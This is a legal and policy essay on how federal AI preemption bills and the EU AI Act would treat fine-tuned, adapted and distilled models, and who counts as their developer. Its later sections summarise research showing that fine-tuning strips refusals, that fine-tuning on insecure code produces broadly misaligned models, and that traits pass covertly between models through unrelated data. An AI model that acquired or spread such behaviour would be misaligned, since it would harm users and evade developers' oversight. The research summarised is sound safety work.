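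Both decisions depend on a preemption clause written by Congress. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld another California ban on selling pork, this time from pigs kept in cruel confinement. Perault and Ramaswamy discuss that case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, because the challengers relied on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Court found the burden on interstate trade too small, since farmers could change all their operations, keep separate ones for California or stop selling there. So a state may use a sales ban to change production elsewhere, unless Congress has barred states from regulating that kind of production.

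### How narrow "specifically regulating" is

Bullock places GAAIA's phrase between a narrower one and a broader one. The narrower phrase comes from the CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on commercial email, which displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate the subject. He reads this as a test of what the state law says on its face. The other phrase, "relating to", is much broader. The table uses a hypothetical state law that forbids companies from offering children any chatbot that users can prompt to encourage self-harm. It leaves savings clauses aside.

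| Words in the federal law | What a judge would ask | Result for the hypothetical law |
|---|---|---|
| "expressly regulates" model development | Does the state law name development and regulate it? | Survives, because it names only the offering of chatbots |
| "specifically regulating" model development | Unsettled | On Bullock's test, depends on whether companies can comply without retraining |
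| "relating to" model development | Does the state law have a connection with development? | Probably preempted, because many developers would change their training |

The draft's findings and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* both use the words "specifically targeting." Those words suggest another test, based on a state law's aim, which neither writer develops very far. Under that test, the hypothetical law might survive even if companies had to retrain their models. The essayist hints at this by doubting that a law on systems "specifically" regulates models merely because it makes changing them necessary.

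The doubt is fair, and Bullock himself accepts that the word would protect some laws that affect development without targeting it. But a judge who relied only on a state's declared target would encourage the careful drafting that the Court refused to reward in *National Meat*. The most likely result is probably a compromise in which a law would survive if it leaves companies a workable way to comply outside training, and would otherwise be in serious danger.

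### Four state laws under both readings

**Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act** requires operators, the companies that offer chatbots to the public, to make disclosures, have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, protect minors, and provide account and privacy tools. Bullock lists it among laws that GAAIA might or might not preempt, because companies might be able to satisfy them only through training or fine-tuning. The essay responds that an operator can do everything on Idaho's list at the system layer. Under the act, a model's developer is not liable when another company's chatbot breaks the rules.

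The reply is the stronger argument here. Idaho mostly requires operators to take particular steps, and a company can write a crisis protocol without owning any weights. A law that required a result, such as a chatbot that never encourages self-harm, would be harder to defend. An operator that rents its model might have to switch to a safer one, and developers would retrain their models to keep such customers, much as vehicle makers would have built vehicles for the Los Angeles fleets. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, praised it for "preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children" in the announcement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. Her statement is some evidence of what the draft's supporters intended, but judges give one legislator's statement little weight.

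Texas's TRAIGA forbids building an AI system to make illegal deepfakes or sexual images of children. Another provision covers systems that impersonate a child while describing sexual conduct. Bullock thinks GAAIA would almost certainly preempt these rules because they regulate development. The essay argues that they regulate the development of *systems*, which GAAIA leaves to the states. It adds that the Texas attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system nobody has deployed.

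The first half of that reply is persuasive when someone builds an illegal image service around another party's model. It is weaker when someone fine-tunes a model on illegal images, because fine-tuning is one of GAAIA's examples of development. The point about enforcement does not solve this, because Texas must wait for deployment to sue but may then punish earlier conduct, and GAAIA's savings clause depends on when the activity occurred. A judge could uphold TRAIGA in the first case and find it preempted in the second. Texas could still prosecute under its general laws on child sexual abuse material.

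Colorado's SB 189 regulates automated technology that helps make consequential decisions about people. It puts duties on the developers of these tools and of components intended for them. Bullock lists it among the measures that GAAIA would almost certainly preempt, without separating its parts. According to the essay, a few component makers might be model developers, but most companies under the law are not, so preempting all of it would make no sense.

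Both claims look too confident. Colorado's rules on how a company uses an automated decision should survive, since they apply after deployment. But under GAAIA, the lender with its own credit-scoring formula is a model developer, and so is a hiring-software company that trains a classifier on old applications. Any duty SB 189 puts on how they train would be at risk. The essay already concedes that GAAIA may reach some California privacy rules on companies that use personal information to train decision tools. How much of SB 189 would survive depends partly on how many of Colorado's developers train their own models.

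California's AB 2013, the training-data disclosure law, is the one case where the two sides mostly agree. Bullock expects GAAIA to preempt it, Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists it as preempted, and the essay says the law's documentation rules arguably regulate model development.

That concession weakens the essay's argument about Texas. AB 2013 also names AI "systems" and services, and its duty applies when a company makes one available to Californians, so its wording suggests a law about deployed products. The author puts it on the federal side because the required documents describe how a model was trained, which is a judgment about the law's function. AB 2013 also shows a gap in the test of whether companies can comply without retraining. Publishing a summary of the training data doesn't change a model's weights, so AB 2013 would probably pass that test but fail Bullock's other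 one, as a law that functions primarily to regulate development.

### The facts in dispute

Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "specifically", which only a court or a clearer bill can settle. The rest depends on facts that people can investigate.

How much state law GAAIA would displace depends on how many of the companies that those laws call developers train or fine-tune a model of any size, which someone could count. If few do, GAAIA would displace little beyond the frontier safety laws and training-data rules, but if most sellers of hiring and lending software do, it would displace much more than its defenders expect.

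Engineers can test which harms a company can control without changing the weights, how reliably and at what cost, and whether the controls still work when users try to get around them. The answer may well differ between harm to a suicidal teenager, a copied voice and a biased hiring score, but ARI and the essay each give one answer for nearly every harm.

It also matters whether outsiders can prove harm by testing the finished product. A regulator could send a hiring tool thousands of matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex. If tests like that find most discrimination, states need the training records less than ARI believes.

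Finally, defenders assume that one state's rule on models changes the model everywhere. But a developer that keeps its weights on its own servers might be able to give one state a different version with little extra work, perhaps by adding a small low-rank correction. The assumption is more plausible for published weights, because the developer cannot control which version people in that state download.

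## Other places to draw the line

Bullock and the essay responding to him disagree about how far a line at model development would reach. Other laws and proposals use tests that don't depend on when development ends. Some depend on the computing power used to make a change, others on whether a change gives a product a new purpose or risk, and the FRONTIER Act's test depends on the kind of duty a state imposes. Congress could also set a minimum standard and let states exceed it.

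Most of these tests began as ways to decide which company owes a duty. It is harder to use them to decide which government may impose that duty. A regulator can reconsider a dangerous model that its threshold missed, but if a preemption clause misclassifies a model, a state may lose its power over that model even where no federal rule applies.

### A third of the original computing power

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the company as a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the act's term for the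 risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Suppose the original training took 10^25 operations. The threshold is a third of that, about 3.3 × 10^24. The guidelines also give a common approximation for language models, C ≈ 6PD, where C is the number of operations, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights reaches 10^25 operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on roughly 5.6 trillion more to reach the threshold. A hospital group that fine-tuned it on a billion tokens of discharge notes would use 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a five-thousandth of the threshold.

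P cancels out of the comparison, so whatever the model's size, a modifier reaches the threshold by training on about a third as much data as was used for the original model. The European Commission chose a relative threshold to treat modifiers of large and small models alike. It concedes that few modifications reach the threshold today but expects more to do so later.

Developers often keep the original figure secret. If a modifier does not know it and cannot estimate it, the modifier uses a fixed number instead, which is a third of 10^25 if the original model counts as posing systemic risk and a third of 10^23 otherwise.

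| Original training | Threshold if the modifier knows the figure | Threshold if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 10^25, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^26, systemic risk | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 9 × 10^24, no systemic risk | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

In the last row, a modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute faces a threshold about ninety times lower, and would become a provider after adding less than 0.4% to that compute. A developer that withholds the figure can therefore push duties onto its customers. These duties are fairly light, since the new provider has to document only its own changes and data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for such models.

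GAAIA leaves open whether new weights make a new model, but under the guidelines this depends on who does the training. Everything the original provider does after the start of the large pre-training run, before or after release, belongs to the life of one model. The provider could retrain for years and still have the same model, while another company doing the same work would become the provider of a modified model once it passed the one-third threshold. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's servers, control of the weights is an important factor in deciding which of them modified it.

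Congress could borrow this rule and treat fine-tuning by outsiders as development only when it uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original model. States could then regulate nearly all fine-tuning by customers, and a judge could usually decide which side of the line a case falls on by simple arithmetic. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of how harmful a change is, since a very small fine-tune can remove a model's refusals. The rule also seems to measure each modification separately, so three companies could each add 30% in turn, nearly doubling the original training, without any of them becoming a provider.

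### The 10^26 line and the models below it

American frontier laws use total training compute instead of a share. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same sentence. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 largely share California's definition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of GAAIA with the three state laws.

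A rule based on total compute and a rule based on the share added can classify the same company differently. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the company has a frontier model under the American definition. Under the European rule, it is not a provider because it added only 22% of the original compute.

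The difference is larger when the downloaded model already exceeds the threshold. If the original took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, every fine-tuned version exceeds 10^26, even one that cost a few dollars to make. Under a literal reading, anyone who makes such a version has trained a frontier model. A judge might avoid this result by requiring the company to have supplied most of the computing itself. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives also applies most duties only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. But its duty to publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model has no such minimum, so it could apply to a student who posts a fine-tuned copy online.

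These counts mostly leave out distillation. The European Commission excludes the computing used to train the teacher, and the American definitions count only the original training run and later changes to the model itself. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in 2025 by passing a version of RAISE that covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student cost more than $5 million to train. Later amendments rewrote much of the act to follow California's law.

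The threshold has a larger problem. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Counting later training does not solve this, because the figure already includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*.

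According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. This recommendation is more credible than most corporate advice on regulation because McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which he thinks train less efficiently.

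"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting under backslashN's post, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably did use more than 10^26. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer. But the FRONTIER Act requires a developer's safety framework to cover only its frontier models, so Anthropic's framework could leave out the smaller Claude models even if some were nearly as capable as the largest.

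Regulators could move the line, but a threshold of 10^25 would soon cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that level by the end of 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, and would review every two years whether an increase was warranted. Allowing only increases is hard to defend after Anthropic's disclosure. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing, so a fixed threshold misses more models over time, and raising it would make that worse.

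The EU's line at 10^25 operations is easier to correct. Crossing it creates only a presumption that a model is among the most capable. A provider can argue that its model is not, and the Commission can designate a model below the line or change the line itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended a similar approach, in which computing power is a first filter for finding models that deserve closer tests, and the results of those tests help decide what safeguards a developer needs. Under a preemption clause, a court would determine which government's law applied by counting operations alone, however dangerous the model turned out to be.

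Legislators could look for a better measure of capability, but each candidate has gaps. Kaplan discusses pre-training loss, which is essentially a model's average error in predicting text, measured as −log p. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on it. Loss reflects gains from better algorithms as well as from more computing, but it does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, where a model learns much of what makes it useful as an agent.

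### A change of purpose or risk

Article 25 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, and its test does not depend on computing power. A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the act or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

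This test covers changes that a line drawn at the weights would miss. Suppose a company rents a general-purpose chatbot, writes a system prompt that tells it to rank job applicants, and sells the result to employers. The company has made the system high-risk without changing any weights and with almost no computing power. A company that fine-tuned the same chatbot to write in a friendlier tone would probably have no new obligations under Article 25.

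But a company can take on the duties without the means to perform them. The company selling the hiring tool would have to show that it manages risks and uses suitable data, even though another company trained the model. Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate and share information, but the provider does not have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so a careful provider will put that in its contract.

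Planned changes are another weak point. Future updates that a provider describes in its original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This is sensible for a system that keeps learning, but it gives providers a reason to write broad plans, and someone has to decide how broad a plan can be.

Colorado's 2024 AI act, the forerunner of SB 189, based its definition of a developer more directly on risk. A company became a developer if it deliberately changed an AI system in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. The act exempted changes that a system made by learning after deployment, if the deployer's first impact assessment had anticipated them. The definition fits the act's purpose well, but it is partly circular, because a company often cannot tell whether a change creates a risk of discrimination until it has tested for one, and testing is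 among the things such laws are meant to make developers do.

That may be tolerable when deciding who owes a duty, since a cautious company can test anyway. It works badly as a preemption rule. A judge would have to decide whether a change had created a new risk before knowing whether the state could regulate it, and the state would have to gather evidence about a product it might have no power over.

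The EU has not yet tried Article 25 in practice either. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Article 25 is in the postponed chapter, so its test will probably not bind anyone until December 2027. The one-third rule concerns duties that already apply, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

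| EU duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | Apply since 2 August 2025, with Commission fines possible since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency, including marks on synthetic media | Mostly apply since 2 August 2026; the marking duty reached older systems on 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
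| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

### The kind of duty a state imposes

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on developers in the act's three subjects: catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says this matches preemption to the functions the federal act would take over, and that the sponsors aimed it at laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The clause would cover a state's demand for catastrophic-risk test results whether the developer ran the tests before release or a year after, so a judge would not have to decide whether a given update to a model was development.

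The clause would divide each state's law duty by duty. The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum for the state laws.

| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | Within section 9's subjects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Pay for outside audits | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
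| File ownership details | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | No | Probably not |

For the first three duties, Congress would replace state rules with similar federal ones. The whistleblower rules would probably survive, because protecting an employee who speaks up is different from requiring the company to disclose information. Ownership filings are harder to classify. They don't address catastrophic risk, but the audit subject includes some state registration requirements, and a company would argue that these filings are among them.

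Sorting by function has the odd result that a state might be able to ban a dangerous release outright but not to require a licence for it. Section 9 preempts a state rule that a developer must get outside approval before release, if the rule relates to catastrophic risk. It does not clearly preempt a law that forbids developers to release any model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, because that law, though a much heavier burden than publishing a report, does not require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A developer would probably challenge the ban as an obstacle to the federal scheme, which lets the Secretary of Commerce decide when a frontier model is too dangerous. The challenge might succeed, but it would rest on implied preemption, which is less predictable than an express clause.

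The function test also depends on the compute threshold, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models. Under that definition, a state law about similar dangers from smaller models is not a law about catastrophic risk. California could therefore arguably lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 and require reports and audits for models between 10^25 and 10^26. According to Anthropic, these could include many of the Claude models released in 2026. Developers would answer that Congress chose 10^26 and allowed only increases, so a state that set a lower threshold would be undoing a federal choice. The state's best reply is that Congress imposed no federal duties on those models and did not say that others couldn't regulate them. The sponsors could resolve this by adding a sentence to the bill, and doing so matters more now than it did in July.

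### A federal minimum with stricter state laws above it

Congress could avoid most of these classifications by setting a national minimum that leaves stricter state laws in force. The federal minimum wage works this way. An employer in a state with a higher minimum pays the higher one, and no court has to decide which government regulates which part of the job.

A floor is simple to apply when a stricter law requires more of the same thing. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Two safety frameworks are harder to rank if one requires more testing for biological weapons and the other requires better security for the model weights. Federal health privacy rules leave "more stringent" state laws in force, and the health department had to write a definition of that term with several parts. A floor for AI would need a similar definition,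 unless Congress preserved every state law that a company could obey alongside the federal one.

The industry mainly objects that a floor would let the strictest state govern the whole country. Ball and Rozenshtein made the same complaint about California's SB 1047. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 added that differing state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.

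The objection is weak against current frontier laws because their heavier duties apply only to large companies, which can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest version of each duty. The objection is stronger against laws that control what a model learns. If one state required developers to train models to refuse certain medical questions and another required models to answer them, a floor would preserve both laws and might force developers to offer two versions of a model.

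The FRONTIER Act would let states help enforce federal duties instead of making those duties a floor. A state attorney general who opts in could receive incident reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day, after notifying federal officials. If the federal Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. States could therefore enforce the federal duties when the federal government does not, but they could not strengthen them, as a floor would allow. Developers most want Congress to prevent states from adding stronger duties.

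## Who has developed a fine-tuned or distilled model

Any of these laws would leave courts to decide who a model's developer is. This is obvious when one company trains a model from random weights, but fine-tuning and distillation divide the work among companies that may have no dealings with each other. A company that does very little of the training can still change how the model behaves.

### Adapters

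Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each fine-tuned version takes up as much storage as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the Microsoft paper that introduced low-rank adaptation, uses GPT-3 as an example. GPT-3's 175 billion weights filled 350 gigabytes, so a company that fully fine-tuned a version for each of 100 customers would have needed 35 terabytes of storage.

Low-rank adaptation avoids this by leaving the original weights W unchanged and training the small correction BA, called an adapter. At GPT-3's width, a square weight matrix is 12,288 by 12,288 and holds 150,994,944 numbers. At rank 4, B is 12,288 by 4 and A is 4 by 12,288, so training adjusts only 98,304 numbers, or one for every 1,536 in W. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices per layer this way and got a file of about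 35 megabytes. One copy of GPT-3 plus 100 such adapters would need about 354 gigabytes.

A company can keep the base model loaded and choose an adapter for each request, or it can merge an adapter by adding BA to the weight matrix W. To change tasks after merging, it subtracts BA and adds a different adapter. Merging changes nearly every number in W, so a judge who measured a modification by the share of weights changed would get less than 0.1% for a separate adapter and close to 100% for a merged one, although both compute the same function.

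People also share adapters without the base model. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) mentions a growing number of them on public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. An adapter's maker could also sell the file to buyers who supply the base model themselves. The seller might argue that the file is not a model under GAAIA because it does nothing useful alone, and that it is only the "other software" with which people combine a model already on the market. But the maker had to run the base model and adapter together to train the adapter, so the new function existed before anyone bought the file.

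The developer is harder to identify when a user adds two adapters, made by two other people, to the same base model, giving W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Nobody trained that combination. The user changed the weights but set no training objective, and neither maker knew about the other's adapter. Under GAAIA, a developer must both set objectives and perform or direct the work on the weights, so the definition may not cover the user or either maker.

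### Hosted fine-tuning

Some laboratories fine-tune their closed models for customers. The customer uploads example conversations and chooses a few settings. The laboratory then trains the model on its own computers, stores the result and gives the customer access through an API. The customer never receives the weights and may not know how the laboratory changed them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives no details of its fine-tuning procedures, so a customer cannot tell whether OpenAI trained an adapter or updated all of the model's weights.

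GAAIA defines development as acts "performed or directed" by a developer. The laboratory clearly performs the training. The customer chooses the examples the model learns to imitate and orders the training for its own purposes, which in ordinary English sounds like directing it. But the customer's lawyers could argue that a company does not direct work it cannot watch, stop or inspect afterwards.

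If ordering a fine-tuning run counts as directing it, the customer is the developer, and the laboratory may not be one because it did not choose the objective. If ordering the run doesn't count, the fine-tuned model may have no developer. A judge would probably avoid that result by finding that the laboratory helped set the objective, since it wrote the training algorithm and decided which data to accept.

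Who counts as the developer of a fine-tuned model affects state law because GAAIA's definition of development covers only a developer's acts. Suppose a state forbids training on patient records without consent, and a hospital group uploads its records to an AI laboratory's fine-tuning service. If neither is a developer, no development has taken place under GAAIA and the ban stands. If either is, GAAIA might displace the ban, depending on whether fine-tuning makes a new model.

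Other definitions treat the laboratory and the customer differently. The FRONTIER Act counts anyone who "trains, or owns" a model as a developer, which covers the laboratory but leaves the customer's status unclear. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025 would probably cover the customer too, because it counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a product as a developer and treats fine-tuning as part of design. State definitions vary, and some could cover nearly any business that meaningfully modifies an AI system, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*.

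ARI describes a developer as controlling "training data, fine-tuning, and safety techniques". In hosted fine-tuning, the customer controls most of the training data, while the laboratory controls most of the safety techniques.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the data and objective | Who runs the training | Who holds the finished weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a downloaded model | The company modifying it | The same company | The same company |
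| Published adapter | The adapter's maker | The adapter's maker | Anyone who adds it to the base model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The customer, within the laboratory's rules | The laboratory | The laboratory |
| Distillation | The student's developer, though the teacher writes the answers | The student's developer | The student's developer |

### Small changes with wide effects

A small amount of training can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. Ignoring small modifications, as the EU's one-third rule does, would simplify these cases but could miss such changes.

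In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a customer could weaken a laboratory's safety training by accident. They fine-tuned a Meta chat model and, through OpenAI's hosted service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on ordinary, harmless instructions still weakened the models' refusals. After GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on the Alpaca examples, its rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose from about 5% to about 32%. Deliberately harmful examples weakened refusals more, with much less data. Those models are now old, and the figures are a poor guide to current services.

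In 2025 Betley and colleagues described an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant did not mention to the user. The models then praised dictators, recommended crimes and gave other disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected. The rate was only 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance, which is the better guide to how often the problem appears.

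Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user asked for the same insecure code for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared in models trained on that version. The two datasets contained the same code and needed similar amounts of computing, so a test based on the size of the change would have given the same result for both. The examples differed in what they implied about why the assistant was writing insecure code.

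The July 2026 study traced the effect to patterns in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Four unrelated kinds of harmful training data drew on a shared set of patterns that were already present before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed those patterns throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned, misaligned answers rose as high as 45.4%. This suggests that the customer's data activates patterns left by the original developer's training.

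Other evidence also suggests that the original model influences how a fine-tuned model behaves. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict a fine-tuned model's scores on particular questions from the original model's activations before any narrow fine-tuning. If the original developer's work partly determines the harm, then the original developer and the fine-tuner will often both have contributed to the behaviour.

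The way a model is fine-tuned also affects whether it becomes misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. Stopping early requires access to checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, which a customer of a closed service may not have. On closed services, lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, removed 76.5% of the misalignment. So in hosted fine-tuning, the laboratory can partly prevent a side effect of data that the customer chose.

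Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight Meta model on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The studies used different data and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a model's size is a poor guide to whether a customer's data will make it misaligned.

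Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little further training could quickly repair a misaligned model, but most of that apparent repair disappeared once they controlled for answer length. A company that told a regulator it had fixed a model this way might have changed the model's style more than its judgement.

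*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), a benchmark covering eight open models and 13 datasets, also shows that two fine-tuned models can have the same misalignment rate but misbehave in different ways. It therefore measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and compares each model with versions trained on harmless data. If a law treated a model as new after "a significant change in behaviour", a regulator would need measurements at least this detailed to apply it.

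### Distillation as use and development

When a company distils a model, it uses a deployed model, the teacher, to answer questions, and develops another, the student, by training it on those answers. Fortune (2026) reports, for example, that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to generate early post-training data for its own model, Inkling. It would still be odd to call Moonshot one of Inkling's developers, because it did not choose the questions, select the answers or decide what Inkling was for.

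Suppose a state forbade companies from training a model on a chatbot's answers without permission from the chatbot's provider. The state would say it was regulating the use of a product already on the market, which GAAIA's savings clause protects. A developer would say the state was restricting its training data. The developer has the better argument, because the rule applies only to people who are training models. The state would have a stronger argument for a rule against opening accounts under false names, because that rule would apply whatever the user does with the answers.

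Legislators would also have to define distillation, and a definition can easily miss part of the practice. The text published by the New York State Senate, for example, covered "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. This leaves out cases where the two models are the same size. It might also leave out reinforcement learning in which the larger model only grades the smaller one's attempts, since the smaller model is not then learning to copy the larger one's answers.

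### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also acquire a trait that is not visible in its training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed sequences that did not fit the required format, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. In one experiment, the share of the student's answers that named the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 12% to about 60%. They called this subliminal learning. The trait transferred reliably when teacher and student shared a base model and generally failed to transfer when they did not.

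A simplified calculation shows why the shared base matters. Suppose both models start from weights θ₀ and someone then shifts the teacher's weights slightly, by d. On any text, the teacher's output changes by about Jd, where J is a table showing how much each output responds to each weight. One small step of training the student to match that output shifts the student's weights by about ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply this shift by d:

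dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student either moves toward the teacher or does not move in that direction, even if the text is only a list of numbers. When the two models start from different weights, their tables J differ, and the calculation no longer guarantees this.

The calculation covers a teacher whose weights someone has changed, but in many of the experiments the researchers used only a system prompt to give the teacher its preference. An instruction in one model's prompt could therefore change another model's weights. A developer who inspected the student's data would have found only numbers.

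Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in OpenAI's models and in a small open model from Alibaba, and other researchers have since found it in one from Google. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect arises from training with adapters. If that is right, full fine-tuning should be much less likely to produce it. Outsiders can't easily check whether this explains the original results on GPT models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains them.

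Subliminal learning is mainly a risk for companies that train one copy of a model on data from another copy, as many users of the same open base model might. It is less likely to explain what a model learns from a rival laboratory's model, because the two usually start from different weights. In that case, the model learns mostly from the explicit content of the rival model's answers.

### The 2026 dispute over distilling Claude

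On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. Anthropic accepted that distillation is a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models, but objected to rivals covertly extracting Claude's abilities in breach of its terms. It said it had traced the campaigns through IP addresses, account records and, in some cases, information from other companies.

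Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. By September, the counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) were much higher.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
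|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No comparable count |

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on 27 July. It said they lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, because many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Thinking Machines' use of Kimi supports that last point, but Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, whereas Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. Caixin Global (2026) reports that American companies including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter urging policymakers not to confuse an ordinary training method with unauthorised copying.

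In September, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) backed Anthropic in a joint advisory. They named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. According to Caixin Global, OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed hard for the investigation, so the advisory is not entirely independent support. Anthropic's account is detailed enough to make large-scale collection likely, but the number of exchanges cannot show how much of a student model's ability came from Claude and how much from its developer's own work.

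Some of the conduct Anthropic describes would be hard to classify as either development or deployment. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. By this account, a Moonshot customer who thought they were using Kimi could have been using Claude, and that conversation could become training data for a later Kimi model.

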